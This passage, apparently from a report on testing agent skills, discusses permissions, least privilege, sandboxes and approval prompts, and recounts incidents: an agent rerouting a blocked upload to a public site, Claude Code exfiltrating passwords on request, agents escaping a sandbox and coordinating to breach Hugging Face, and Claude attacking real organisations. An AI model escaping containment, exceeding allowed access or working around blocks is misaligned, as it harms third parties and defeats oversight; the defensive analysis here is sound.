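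They attribute the decline to overfitting. The numbers are consistent with that but don't rule out other causes, such as skills that grew too long or complicated. The differences are also small and come from one model on one benchmark.

The same benchmark offers some evidence that self-written tests provide useful feedback. Skills written with neither web research nor tests scored 74.5%. Adding only the tests raised this to 80.8%, and adding only the research raised it to 80.6%. Both scores are still slightly below the 81.6% achieved without a skill, so the tests mostly recovered the performance lost by using untested skills.

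Software developers deal with overfitting by holding some tests back. The agent repairs its skill against one set of tests, and admission depends on a second set that the agent never sees. The fresh flag in *unix-ctf*, the library of shell techniques, works this way. Holding tests back doesn't help if the same model wrote both sets from the same misunderstanding of the task. At least some of the expected results have to come from elsewhere, such as a person, a trusted program or random strings that the tester planted in the input.

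None of these experiments used tasks on a desktop interface. SkillsBench runs in a terminal, and SocialMaze consists of reasoning problems. *SkillsBench* warns that its results may not transfer to agents that use a graphical interface. On a desktop, an agent writing its own tests would also have to decide where to look for evidence, so error rates could well be higher. But newer models have since overtaken the ones used in these studies and may write better tests.

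### Testing a skill before anyone knows the task

CoEvoSkills and OpenSkill each wrote a skill for one known task and then scored it on that task. A skill in a library has to work for tasks that nobody has thought of yet, and the agent has to find the skill before it can use it.

In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured how much performance drops as conditions become more realistic. They collected 34,198 public skills and ran 84 SkillsBench tasks under a series of such conditions, three times each. Curated skills are those that come with the benchmark, and they often amount to a step-by-step guide for the task. The table gives pass rates in percent.

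| Condition | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated skills, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4 | 38.5 | 41.2 |
| Curated skills, agent decides which to load | 51.2 | 38.9 | 31.6 |
| Agent searches the collection, curated skills included | 40.1 | 33.5 | 26.7 |
| Agent searches the collection, curated skills removed | 38.4 | 19.8 | 19.7 |
| No skills | 35.4 | 21.8 | 20.5 |

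Claude's gain from using skills shrank from 20 points to three when it had to find the skills itself. The other two models did slightly worse with skills they found themselves than with none. Much of the loss came before any skill ran. Even when the curated skills were already available, Claude loaded all of them in only 49% of runs, and adding a few irrelevant skills lowered this to 31%. The best search method placed 65.5% of the right skills among its top five results. Voyager reached 96.5% on a comparable measure, but with a far smaller library.

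Liu and colleagues then tried two ways for an agent to improve the skills it had found. In the first, a model invented sample requests for a skill, ran an agent on them with and without the skill, judged whether the skill had helped, and revised it. Because the model didn't know the actual task, this is the closest of these experiments to testing a skill for a library. The effect was small and uneven. With curated skills in the collection, Claude's pass rate rose from 40.1% to 42.0%, while Qwen's fell from 26.7% to 26.2%. With the curated skills removed, Claude's rate fell by a point and Qwen's rose by almost five.

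In the second method, the agent attempted the actual task, judged its own result without seeing the real tests, and rewrote the skills based on that judgment. This helped in seven of nine comparisons and raised Claude's score from 40.1% to 48.2%. But Kimi's score fell from 33.5% to 26.7%, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the model misjudged which skills were useful. The method also helped little when the collection had no suitable skills. They say refinement multiplies the quality of the original skills but can't supply knowledge those skills lack.

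Most evidence on skills still comes from conditions like the top two rows of that table, where someone has picked the right skills in advance. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) makes this criticism and proposes a benchmark to address it. Each model will attempt research tasks with no skill, with a curated skill, and with a whole installed library to choose from. It will do this both with and without memory of earlier work, because agents in real use rarely start with none.

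## What do permission boundaries do to a skill that passed its tests?

Suppose a tester runs `export_and_archive` from an administrator's terminal on 59 different realistic folders, and every run succeeds. By the formula in the previous section, this supports a claim of 95% reliability, but only for people with administrator rights. If only administrators can write to the archive folder, the skill will fail every time on an ordinary account. A snapshot preserves permissions along with the rest of the computer's starting state, so someone who always tests from the same snapshot and account will never notice the problem.

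### What a skill meets on each system

A program normally has all the rights of the account that starts it. IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* points out that this includes any PowerShell or Python script that an agent launches.

On Linux, each file and folder has an owner, a group and a mode. The mode sets whether the owner, the group and everyone else may read, write or execute it. Adding or removing a file requires write permission on the folder, so moving a file between folders requires it on both. A script without that permission immediately gets a "Permission denied" error, which the agent can react to unless the script catches it and carries on. The script could request administrator rights with `sudo`, but that usually requires a password, which an unattended skill shouldn't have.

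On Windows, even an administrator's programs usually start without administrator rights. User Account Control (UAC) requires someone to approve giving a program those rights, which is called elevation. Microsoft's *How User Account Control Works* describes an exception in which a program inherits the rights of the program that started it. A skill launched from an elevated terminal therefore gets administrator rights without a prompt, so the tester may not realise that it needs them.

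By default, the User Account Control prompt appears on the secure desktop, a separate screen that only Windows processes can access, according to Microsoft's *How User Account Control works*. An agent can't see the prompt in a screenshot or click on it, so the run stops until a person responds. On a standard account, Windows can either ask for an administrator's credentials or refuse automatically with an "Access denied" error. Most organisations that give staff standard accounts choose automatic refusal to reduce help-desk calls, according to Microsoft's *User Account Control*. If someone does enter an administrator's credentials, the program runs as that administrator, so a path such as "my Documents" leads to the administrator's folder instead of the user's.

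Windows also limits which programs can control which windows. Microsoft's *Event 1042* explains that User Interface Privilege Isolation prevents a program with lower rights from sending window messages to one with higher rights. A skill that clicks through an installer may work in a test where the skill and the installer both run with elevated rights. On an ordinary account, its clicks have no effect on the elevated installer, and the function that sends them doesn't report why. Screen readers and similar software can get an exemption called UI Access, but only if they are digitally signed and installed in a protected folder. Microsoft's *Why is it so hard to write a program* (2012) explains that these conditions are strict because the exemption bypasses the protection. A script that an agent just wrote could not meet them, though a company that sells agents could.

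On a Mac, permissions depend on the application as well as the account. Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS* says applications need the user's consent to open files in Documents, Downloads, Desktop, iCloud Drive and network volumes. An application needs separate permission to control other applications, whether through accessibility functions or automation commands. FRIDAY's dark-mode tool, which sends AppleScript commands, would need the automation permission. Screen recording requires its own permission, and without it a screenshot generally leaves out other applications' windows.

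If the user selects a file in an open dialog or drags it in, macOS treats this as consent, but a program that opens the file by itself can trigger a prompt, as The Eclectic Light Company's *Gaining access to privacy-protected folders* (2025) explains. According to the company's *Privacy* (2026), macOS allows access to a protected folder if the user has already granted it, asks if there is no decision yet, and refuses without asking if the user has turned access off. A tester who clicks "Allow" on the first run therefore won't see the prompt again. A script usually also relies on the permissions of the application that launched it, so one that works from the Terminal may fail when the agent's own application runs it.

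The table compares two versions of `export_and_archive` under different permissions. One runs commands, and the other clicks through the office application and the file manager. On Windows, only administrators can write to the archive folder. On the Mac, both folders are inside Documents.

| Permission set | Version that runs commands | Version that clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Windows test machine, administrator account, UAC turned off | Finishes | Finishes |
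| Windows, administrator account, not elevated | Gets an error at the archive step | Waits for an elevation prompt it can't see |
| Windows, standard account, automatic refusal | Gets an error at the archive step | Meets an error dialog |
| Mac, no decision yet about Documents | Waits for consent | Can't start without the accessibility and screen recording permissions |
| Mac, access to Documents turned off | Fails without a prompt | May still move the files, because the file manager has its own access |

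The last cell shows why controlling other applications needs its own permission. Apple says the requirement is meant to stop programs from using this control to get around other protections.

### When the test had more rights than the user

If the system refuses access halfway through a task, it can leave files in a worse state than if it refuses at the start. Suppose the archive is on another drive, so moving a spreadsheet means copying it and then deleting the original. The system could refuse access at any of four steps. The table shows what would happen to a folder of twelve spreadsheets, both if the program stopped at the first error and if it ignored errors and continued.

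| Refused step | Program stops | Program continues |
|---|---|---|
| Read the source folder | Nothing has changed | Nothing has changed, but the program may report success with zero files |
| Create the PDF | Nothing has changed | Twelve originals are in the archive, with no PDFs |
| Copy to the archive | One PDF exists, and all originals are still in place | Twelve PDFs exist, and all twelve originals are gone |
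| Delete the original | One PDF exists, and one spreadsheet is in both folders | Twelve PDFs exist, and all spreadsheets are in both folders |

The third row is the most dangerous. If the program ignores the failed copy and deletes the original, an ordinary permission error destroys the user's work. A tester with administrator rights would never see this, because the copy would always succeed.

Stopping at the first error is safer but can still cause trouble later. The PDF in the third and fourth rows is the same kind of leftover file that misled the skill in the earlier `march.pdf` example. A better version would create and remove a small test file in each folder before changing anything else. This would catch most missing permissions but would miss any spreadsheet with stricter settings than its folder.

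If a skill has four steps that the system can allow or refuse, there are 16 combinations of permissions. If the program stops at the first refusal, five tests are enough: one with everything allowed, and one with a refusal at each step. The four refusal tests need their own postcondition, because a refused run can't meet the usual one. This postcondition could require the skill to report the error, keep every original file readable and list any files it had already changed.

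The agent's response to a refusal needs testing too, because the agent may look for another way to complete the task. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated check blocked the attempt. An agent that can't write to the archive folder might choose a different folder or try to change the folder's permissions.

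### When the test had nothing to lose

The opposite error occurs when a skill passes its tests on an empty machine and then runs on a computer with private files and saved passwords. The program hasn't changed, but its permissions now give it access to much more.

Suppose `export_and_archive` defaults to the home folder when the agent doesn't specify a source folder. On the test machine, the home folder held only twelve practice spreadsheets. On a real computer, the skill might convert and move tax records, or spreadsheets that colleagues are using in a synchronised folder. Suppose the skill also saves its environment variables (the settings a program receives when it starts) to a log in the archive for debugging. These held no secrets on the test machine, but on a programmer's computer they often contain access keys. If the archive is a shared drive, everyone who can read the drive can also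 read those keys.

The test result was correct for the twelve practice spreadsheets, but the skill had no opportunity to do harm on that machine. A tester can create opportunities by planting fake keys and private-looking files, then checking whether the skill reads, moves or copies them.

Even a skill that behaves the same way everywhere can have too much access for a particular task. *SkillScope* (2026) calls this task-conditioned over-privilege. An action is over-privileged if the user's request doesn't authorise it or the task doesn't need it. Reading the whole Documents folder may be necessary to archive everything in it, but not to archive one project. Testing the skill without a specific request therefore can't show whether its access is appropriate.

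### Giving a skill only what it needs

Least privilege is the rule that a program gets only the permissions its task needs. To apply it to a skill, someone has to list those permissions, and something other than the agent has to enforce the list.

*SkillGuard* (2026) adapts Android's system of app permissions to agent skills. Each skill comes with a manifest, a file that declares the permissions it may require. Each entry specifies a capability and whether to allow it, and can add limits such as particular folders. The entry also has a priority, which resolves conflicts with other entries, and a message that explains the rule to the user. The capabilities don't depend on the names of an agent's tools, so the same manifest could work with different agents. Some permissions, such as changing the agent's own policy, belong to a protected "system" level.

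For `export_and_archive`, the list might allow reading, creating and deleting files in the source folder, creating files in the archive, and running the office converter. It would deny network access. This would protect the rest of the computer but not the twelve spreadsheets, because a skill that moves files needs permission to delete the originals. The list also can't easily express the rule that each original must have a good copy before the skill deletes it, so the program and its tests have to ensure that.

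*Progent* (2025) checks each of an agent's tool calls against a set of rules before the call runs. A developer wraps each tool to add this check. The rules allow or forbid a tool under certain conditions and can specify what to do instead if a call is blocked. A language model can write rules for each request and update them as the task progresses.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), a review of such defences, identifies two weaknesses in this design. The guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, which are hard to write by hand, and if a model updates the rules, malicious text in a tool's result might cause it to loosen them. Stored programs add another difficulty because a call to `export_and_archive` may be a single tool call. A check at that level can restrict the two folder arguments but can't detect which files the program opens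 while it is running. The operating system can also limit which files the program opens.

Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) use the operating system in this way. A developer or administrator writes a policy that lists the files and network destinations an agent or generated code may use. *Microsoft Execution Containers*, the company's announcement of the general release in October 2026, says that the code can't give itself more access because it doesn't control the policy. In the announcement's example, a coding agent can read a server's configuration but not modify it, even if modifying it looks like the fastest way to finish the task.

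MXC can also help a developer find out what to put on the list. Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* describes three modes. Enforcement blocks anything that isn't allowed, Learning blocks and records it, and Permissive records it but lets it through. These records are available only for process containers, the lightest type, on Windows. A list built from them covers only what the program tried to do during the recorded runs. If none of those runs included a password-protected spreadsheet, for example, the list may lack a permission the skill needs to handle one.

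Combining skills makes least privilege harder. If skill i needs the set of permissions P_i, a chain of k skills needs

P = P₁ ∪ P₂ ∪ … ∪ P_k.

Suppose one skill summarises payroll files and has no network access, while another sends email but can't read private files. Neither can leak the payroll alone. If the agent runs both as one program with the combined permissions, either part can read the files and send them. Running each skill as a separate program with its own permissions avoids this, but the email skill still receives whatever the first skill passes to it, so someone has to control what moves between skills as well as what each skill can access.

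### Separate accounts for agents on Windows

Since late 2025, Microsoft has been testing an "agent workspace" that gives an agent its own Windows account and desktop. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes it as a preview that is off by default and that only an administrator can turn on. The agent can request access to six of the user's folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In newer preview builds, the user can choose "Allow always", "Ask every time" or "Never allow" for each agent. The choice applies to all six folders and all of the agent's skills.

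MXC offers a similar arrangement in its session containers, which have a separate account, desktop and clipboard and are intended for agents that use graphical applications. Microsoft says it will soon add management of agent identities through Entra, its account service for organisations. Clubic reports that the general release is recent and that a stronger form of isolation, which uses small virtual machines for the riskiest operations, is still experimental.

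A skill that passed its tests under the user's own account can fail under a separate one. If the archive is on another drive, the six-folder permission doesn't cover it. In the agent workspace, the agent can by default use applications installed for all users, so `export_and_archive` can't convert anything if the office application was installed for only one person. The home folder belongs to the agent's account, so a skill that looks for spreadsheets there may find none and still report that it has finished.

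But giving the agent a separate account also helps with verification, because a before-and-after comparison can't show who made a change. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) says that running actions under the agent's account clearly distinguishes them from the user's. If a log records which account changed `june.xlsx`, a verifier has much better evidence about whether the skill was responsible.

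### What approval prompts add

Many agents ask the user before running a command. This works only if the user reads and understands the prompt. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests they pay more attention to a whole plan than to one command.

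In a controlled study, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, an automated reviewer that checks each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers rejected only six that auto mode missed.

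Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own projects. People might be more careful with a command that could delete their own files. Even so, a rate of 13.6% for clearly dangerous commands is too low for an approval prompt to count as a reliable safeguard for a skill.

An automated reviewer also has to let useful work through, since one that blocked everything would be safe but useless. Anthropic says that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. But these customers chose to use it, so they may differ from other customers in other ways. More code changes also don't necessarily mean more successful tasks.

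In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, attackers hid malicious instructions in material that the agent would read. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so the evaluation shows little about how much protection auto mode added. Automatic review in OpenAI's Codex agent had a clearer effect, reducing successful attacks on the company's GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

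### Should a validated skill have standing permission?

Standing permission lets a skill run without asking each time. The study supports this in one respect, because fewer routine prompts might leave people more attentive to the important ones. A validated skill also comes with a fixed program, a list of permissions and a record of tests that people can review before approving it. If people examine plans more carefully than single commands, reviewing these once may work better than approving twelve separate file moves.

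The main argument against approving a skill in advance is that the user doesn't yet know how the agent will use it. `export_and_archive` takes two folder paths, and a test on practice folders doesn't show whether the agent should move the payroll next month. Malicious text in a document could also persuade the agent to call a good skill with harmful arguments. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) warns that malicious skills can exploit approval fatigue and users' tendency to grant too much access.

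People already grant broad standing permissions. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that allowed some shell commands without a prompt. Many of these rules let an interpreter such as Python run anything. A rule like that for Python covers every Python skill in the library, including those the agent hasn't written yet. Claude Code's auto mode ignores such rules because they would let commands skip its check.

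Standing permission is easier to justify when it is narrow. Microsoft's principles call for agent privileges that are "granular, specific and time bound". For `export_and_archive`, that could mean permission to run one exact version of the program, identified by its hash, on two named folders for the next month. The agent would have to ask again before using another folder or running a repaired version of the program. The user should also have a backup before granting even this limited permission, because a mistake could destroy the only copy of a spreadsheet.

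## What does running a skill in a sandbox protect, and what does it leave exposed?

A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, devices and networks a program can reach. It contains the damage if an untested skill goes wrong, and it lets the tester start every run from the same conditions. If `export_and_archive` deletes twelve spreadsheets instead of archiving them, the tester loses only practice files, and can restore them and try a repaired version on the same folder.

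A sandbox may limit the damage a skill can do or make its tests repeatable, but it doesn't necessarily do both. If a skill can write only to the user's Documents folder, it can't damage the rest of the computer, but each test starts with whatever the last one left in that folder. Restoring a virtual machine to a saved state after every run makes tests repeatable, but if the machine has a real mail account and an open internet connection, a faulty skill can still email the user's customers.

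### What a sandbox shares with the computer

Sandboxes differ mainly in how much they share with the host, the computer they run on. The most important thing they may share is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls files, memory and devices. Programs send it requests, called system calls. If a sandboxed program uses the host's kernel, a flaw in that kernel may let the program escape the sandbox.

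A restricted process is an ordinary program that the kernel prevents from doing certain things. The open-source tool nono applies these limits through Seatbelt on macOS and Landlock on Linux. According to Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026), these limits stay in place for as long as the process runs.

A container has its own file system but uses the host's kernel. A user-space kernel, such as gVisor, is a program that runs between the container and the host's kernel. According to Docker, gVisor intercepts every system call, handles it itself where it can, and passes only heavily restricted requests to the host. The container's isolation then depends on gVisor having no serious flaws.

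A small virtual machine, or microVM, has its own kernel and shares only the hardware. A full desktop virtual machine adds a screen, a mouse, a keyboard and a complete operating system such as Windows. The OSWorld benchmarks use full desktop machines.

Pillar Security, a security company, gives the two times in milliseconds below for particular products. The other entries describe what is typical.

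| Kind | Shares with the host | Start-up | Graphical applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted process | Kernel, installed applications and permitted files | Almost immediate | The user's own, often on the user's own desktop |
| Container | Kernel | About 90 ms (Daytona) | Linux applications, with a virtual display |
| User-space kernel | Kernel, through a filter | Similar to a container | Linux applications, if it supports the system calls they need |
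| Small virtual machine | Hardware | About 150 ms (E2B) | Usually Linux applications, with a virtual display |
| Full desktop virtual machine | Hardware | Seconds to minutes | Any that run on its operating system |

Start-up time matters when a tester wants many clean runs. Starting the small virtual machine 59 times takes about nine seconds, while starting a desktop that needs a minute to boot 59 times takes about an hour. The version of `export_and_archive` that runs commands could use a container with LibreOffice in it, but the version that clicks through a Windows application needs the desktop.

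Containers reveal more about the host than small virtual machines do. Vaughan (2026) reports measurements in which a Daytona sandbox exposed ten details about the host, including the processor model and disk serial numbers. gVisor exposed two details, and two products based on small virtual machines exposed none.

Docker's president, Mark Cavage, gives another reason to prefer virtual machines in TechTarget's *NanoClaw AI agents find a home in Docker Sandboxes*. He says developers build a container on the assumption that it won't change while it runs, but an agent starts by installing packages and modifying files. Docker sells a microVM product, so Cavage has an interest in this argument, but it does apply to agents that write and install their own skills.

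A sandbox's safety depends as much on its settings as on its type. TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5* (September 2026) describes a test of four sandboxes against six types of attack, with fake keys planted inside and outside the working folder. None of the four blocked everything. In one of them, a container, the agent had full administrator rights and wiped the container's entire file system, but the host was untouched. TNG had built two of the four sandboxes, including the container.

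### Snapshot, run, compare, restore

A test of `export_and_archive` in a virtual machine can follow a cycle of four steps:

1. Snapshot. The tester installs the office application, creates the practice folder, records the files' hashes and saves the state of the machine.
2. Run. The skill runs under an account with the permissions its users will have.
3. Compare. The tester copies the results and logs out of the machine and lists every difference from the snapshot.
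4. Restore. The machine returns to the snapshot, ready for the next run.

A control run can remove many of the background changes, such as logs and caches, from the list of differences. The tester restores the snapshot, leaves the machine on for the same length of time without running the skill, and lists what changed. If D₁ is the set of files changed in the run with the skill and D₀ the set changed in the control run, the tester examines

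D₁ \ D₀,

the files in D₁ that aren't in D₀. This works better in a sandbox than on someone's own computer because nobody else is using the machine. It can still miss damage to a file that changes anyway, such as a system log that the skill has emptied.

Some snapshots save only the disk, so the machine has to boot again. Others also save the memory, which brings back open windows and unsaved text. A memory snapshot reproduces the starting state more exactly, but the restored machine may have the wrong time and expired logins, either of which could make a working skill fail.

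Some services can also fork a snapshot, or start several copies from one saved state. A tester could use this to run all five permission tests from the previous section at once. Penligent, another security company, warns that a sandbox that keeps everything forever becomes a long-lived target. For example, if the tester logs in to a real account before taking the snapshot, every copy contains that login.

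### What restoring can't undo

Restoring a snapshot after running a skill undoes only the changes within the part of the world that the snapshot covers. Any changes the skill made outside it remain.

Suppose a new version of `export_and_archive` also emails the PDFs to a client. Restoring the snapshot deletes the machine's record of the email, but the client still has the email. Without that record, the skill sends the PDFs again on the next run, so 59 test runs would send the client 59 copies. The same problem affects orders, payments and changes to a record on a company's server. Sometimes the skill can cancel an order or send a correction, but other people will see those actions too.

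Many sandboxes give the agent access to a folder on the host, and restoring the virtual machine from a snapshot doesn't restore that folder. If files are synchronised with a cloud service, the restored machine will reconnect with older files than the server's copies. Depending on how the sync program resolves the difference, it could download the damaged versions again or overwrite a colleague's newer work.

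### A safer machine is a different machine

A skill can't leak anything that matters from a sandbox with no accounts, network or real data. But a skill that passes there may still fail on a user's computer, because the sandbox can't test how it handles an expired login, a synchronisation conflict or a folder with ten years of oddly named files.

Mock services restore some of the realism. A mock mail server accepts messages and stores them without delivering them, so a tester can check the recipient and attachments of every email. *OSWorld 2.0*'s self-hosted websites serve the same purpose. But a mock reproduces only what its author thought of, and may lack the real service's sending limits, security checks and latest page layout.

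The tester can copy a real folder into the sandbox to test the skill on the oddly named files. The skill can damage the copy without harming the original. The copy contains the same private data, though, so this is safest with the network off.

A tester can also grant access in stages and move on only when the skill has passed the previous one. For the version that sends email, the stages might be:

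| Stage | Data | Accounts and network | Problems it can newly reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invented | None | Faults in the program's logic |
| 2 | Copy of a real folder | None | Old formats, large files, unusual names |
| 3 | Copy of a real folder | Mock mail server | Wrong recipients or attachments |
| 4 | One real folder, with a backup | Real account that can write only to the tester | Logins, sending limits, delays |

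Stage 4 needs a password or access key, which the skill could leak. Some tools therefore keep the real key outside the sandbox. For example, nono gives a tool a stand-in key and permissions that expire with each call. This makes a stolen key nearly useless, but the skill can still misuse the account while it has access, such as by emailing the wrong file.

Giving a model real access has already caused problems in a different kind of test. In a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, testers deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and it took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

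### How Anthropic contains its agents

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, describes three products with three kinds of sandbox. The programmer Simon Willison often complains that companies document their sandboxes too poorly for him to know how far to trust them, but he praised this account as an exception (Willison, 2026).

- When Claude runs code in the claude.ai chat service, it uses a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. The files last for one session, and the code can't reach the user's computer.
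- Claude Code runs on the user's computer as a restricted process. It can read files and write in its workspace, but has no network access by default. This sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%.
- Claude Cowork, for general office work, runs code in a full virtual machine. The machine can reach a folder that the user selects and Claude's own settings folder, and the user's passwords stay outside.

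Anthropic chose the stronger boundary, a virtual machine, for Cowork because office workers are less likely than programmers to understand a command they are asked to approve. At first the entire agent ran in the virtual machine, so the product was unusable if the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent outside, so that only the code it executes runs inside. Companies' security software also couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring. A skill tester has the same problem, because a system-call log recorded on the host may miss what programs do inside the machine.

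Cowork can open a folder as read-only, as read-write, or as read-write without deletion. The last option would stop a faulty run of `export_and_archive` from deleting the originals, but it would also make a correct run fail, because moving a file removes it from the source folder. The skill would have to copy the originals and leave their removal to the user. Even then, the office application could presumably still overwrite `june.xlsx` with a version that lacks its chart.

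An outside researcher showed that files could be sent from Cowork to someone else's account through a connection to Anthropic's own service, which the sandbox had to allow. The virtual machine worked as designed, but the list of permitted destinations didn't distinguish between accounts at the same address. Anthropic's fix rejects any request that doesn't carry the machine's own session token. The company now treats permission to contact an address as permission to use everything the service there offers. Such permission may therefore be far too broad for a skill that needs only one function of a cloud service.

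Anthropic reports that the standard components, such as gVisor and the virtual machine software, held up in all three products, while the parts it had built itself failed. It also found that it couldn't rely on the model to refuse harmful requests. In an internal exercise, an employee unknowingly gave Claude Code a malicious request to send out passwords, and Claude Code complied in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and the network would have stopped this.

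TNG's testers found that Claude Code's built-in sandbox did not restrict file reads or network access, and the agent sent a file of fake keys to an outside server. This seems to contradict Anthropic's statement that the network is off by default, but TNG ran the agent in a mode that bypasses approvals, and the two companies may have used different versions or settings. Testers should check what a sandbox blocks on the machine they are using rather than rely on its documentation.

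Developers can add a sandbox to an existing agent with tools such as nono, Docker Sandboxes, Microsandbox and NVIDIA's OpenShell, which Amiet (2026) compares in *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents*, published by Kudelski Security. nono restricts a process, while Docker Sandboxes and Microsandbox use small virtual machines. Vaughan (2026) explains in *Agent Sandbox Comparison Matrix* that OpenShell fixes its rules for files and processes when it creates the sandbox, but lets an administrator change the network rules while the agent is running. This is convenient for giving an agent different levels of access, but two runs in the same sandbox may have had different network rules, so the test record should include them.

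### NVIDIA's rule against writing skills

NVIDIA, the chip maker, has a team that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, published in January 2026, lists three controls that the team considers mandatory:

- Block network connections except to known destinations.
- Block writing outside the agent's workspace.
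- Block writing to the agent's configuration files, wherever they are.

The operating system should enforce the limits on files because a check on the agent's tool calls, such as the one in *Progent*, can't follow a program once it is running. The team also recommends using a separate kernel, keeping passwords away from the agent, and clearing out sandboxes so that code and secrets don't accumulate. Under the guidance, an action that would break the isolation rules should need the user's approval every time, rather than being approved once and allowed to run repeatedly. This counts against giving standing permission to any skill that needs to reach outside its sandbox.

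The rule on configuration files also covers extensions such as skills and the scripts inside them. The agent must not be able to change these files even with the user's approval, and only the user may edit them directly. NVIDIA's reasons are that these files can run code or shape the agent's behaviour long after the session in which they were changed, and that some of the code runs outside the sandbox. If a malicious document led an agent to edit a skill, the change could therefore keep affecting the agent in later sessions.

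Taken literally, the rule forbids what Voyager, FRIDAY and PreAct do, because all three add their own programs to a library that they later use. A compromise is to let the agent write candidates in its workspace while the library stays read-only. A separate program outside the sandbox tests each candidate, and a person copies the accepted ones into the library. This follows the rule, but every addition has to wait for a person. If the separate program did the copying, the library could grow unattended, but its safety would then depend on the tests. Self-written tests passed 25 of OpenSkill's 43 failures.

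NVIDIA's guidance covers attacks and explicitly leaves out the risk of inaccurate output. Even with all three mandatory controls in place, `export_and_archive` could replace a correct PDF in its workspace with a wrong one.

### Two failures of isolation in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It ran the agents in a sandbox meant to cut them off from the internet, and turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure their full abilities. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents got past the isolation and broke into OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

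The sandbox also failed to keep the agents apart. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by staff of the research non-profit METR and a contractor from Redwood Research, found that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised shared message board. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that roughly 700 agents coordinated. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that about 1,200 worked together to cheat on the tests.

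Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an internal OpenAI team noticed in late May that models under test had reached the internet. OpenAI later acknowledged that early signals could have prompted a faster response.

Outside engineers have mostly blamed the sandbox's design. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, points out that all the agents could reach one shared component with network access. He argues that engineers should assume every sandbox will eventually fail and design it accordingly. The chief executive of Coder, a software company, makes a similar case in TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* and recommends scoring sandboxes on seven layers, including files, network, credentials and logging. Better design would probably have helped, but the agents also used a flaw that nobody knew about, and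 no checklist can rule out such flaws.

One lesson in OpenAI's report is that security controls must be independent of one another. Suppose two controls each fail in 1% of runs. If the failures are independent, both controls fail in 0.01% of runs. If the same mistake disables both, they fail together in 1% of runs, and the second control adds no protection. OpenAI plans to tighten network access, use several layers of confinement, run automated security tests regularly and improve monitoring.

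The evidence on this incident has limits. OpenAI set the terms of METR's investigation and restricted it to the week of the attack, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The investigators also had to search the records with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. One investigator called the AI analysis "very credulous" about the agents' own reasoning.

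OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. A misunderstanding with an outside partner had left the internet connection open, so the models didn't need to break out. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, and it therefore mistook the real systems for part of the exercise, at least at first. One model kept attacking after recognising that a system was real.

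In one incident, software that Claude had published ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. Restoring the test machine could not have undone that. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions.

Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, 59 test runs would have a 0.25% chance of including at least one such run. The actual risk was less evenly spread across runs, since all six involved the same partner's test environment. Either way, the usual number of test runs for a skill gives almost no evidence about whether the sandbox around it is closed.

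Anthropic has since said that it relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Its cybersecurity tests now run without internet access by default, and someone has to verify this before each test. A monitor can block an action and end the run. Anthropic moved its riskiest tests to stronger isolation, and it tells testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment, which may be false. METR will also investigate the incidents, under an agreement that Anthropic says runs for eight weeks at first and covers records from outside the period of the incidents.

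In these incidents, the models had instructions to break into computers, and both companies had removed safeguards that their public products have. Neither company was testing a skill library. A program that converts spreadsheets is far less likely to attack anything, and the incidents provide no failure rate for such programs.

An isolated sandbox can easily make a skill's task impossible, for example by leaving out the mail server it needs. Anthropic warns that agents often look for another way when they can't complete a task, and asks testers to confirm beforehand that each one is solvable. Some of OpenAI's test problems were impossible to solve, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses "difficult tasks without a safe exit" in explaining the incident. The agent that writes and repairs the skills should therefore have an acceptable way to report that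 it can't finish.

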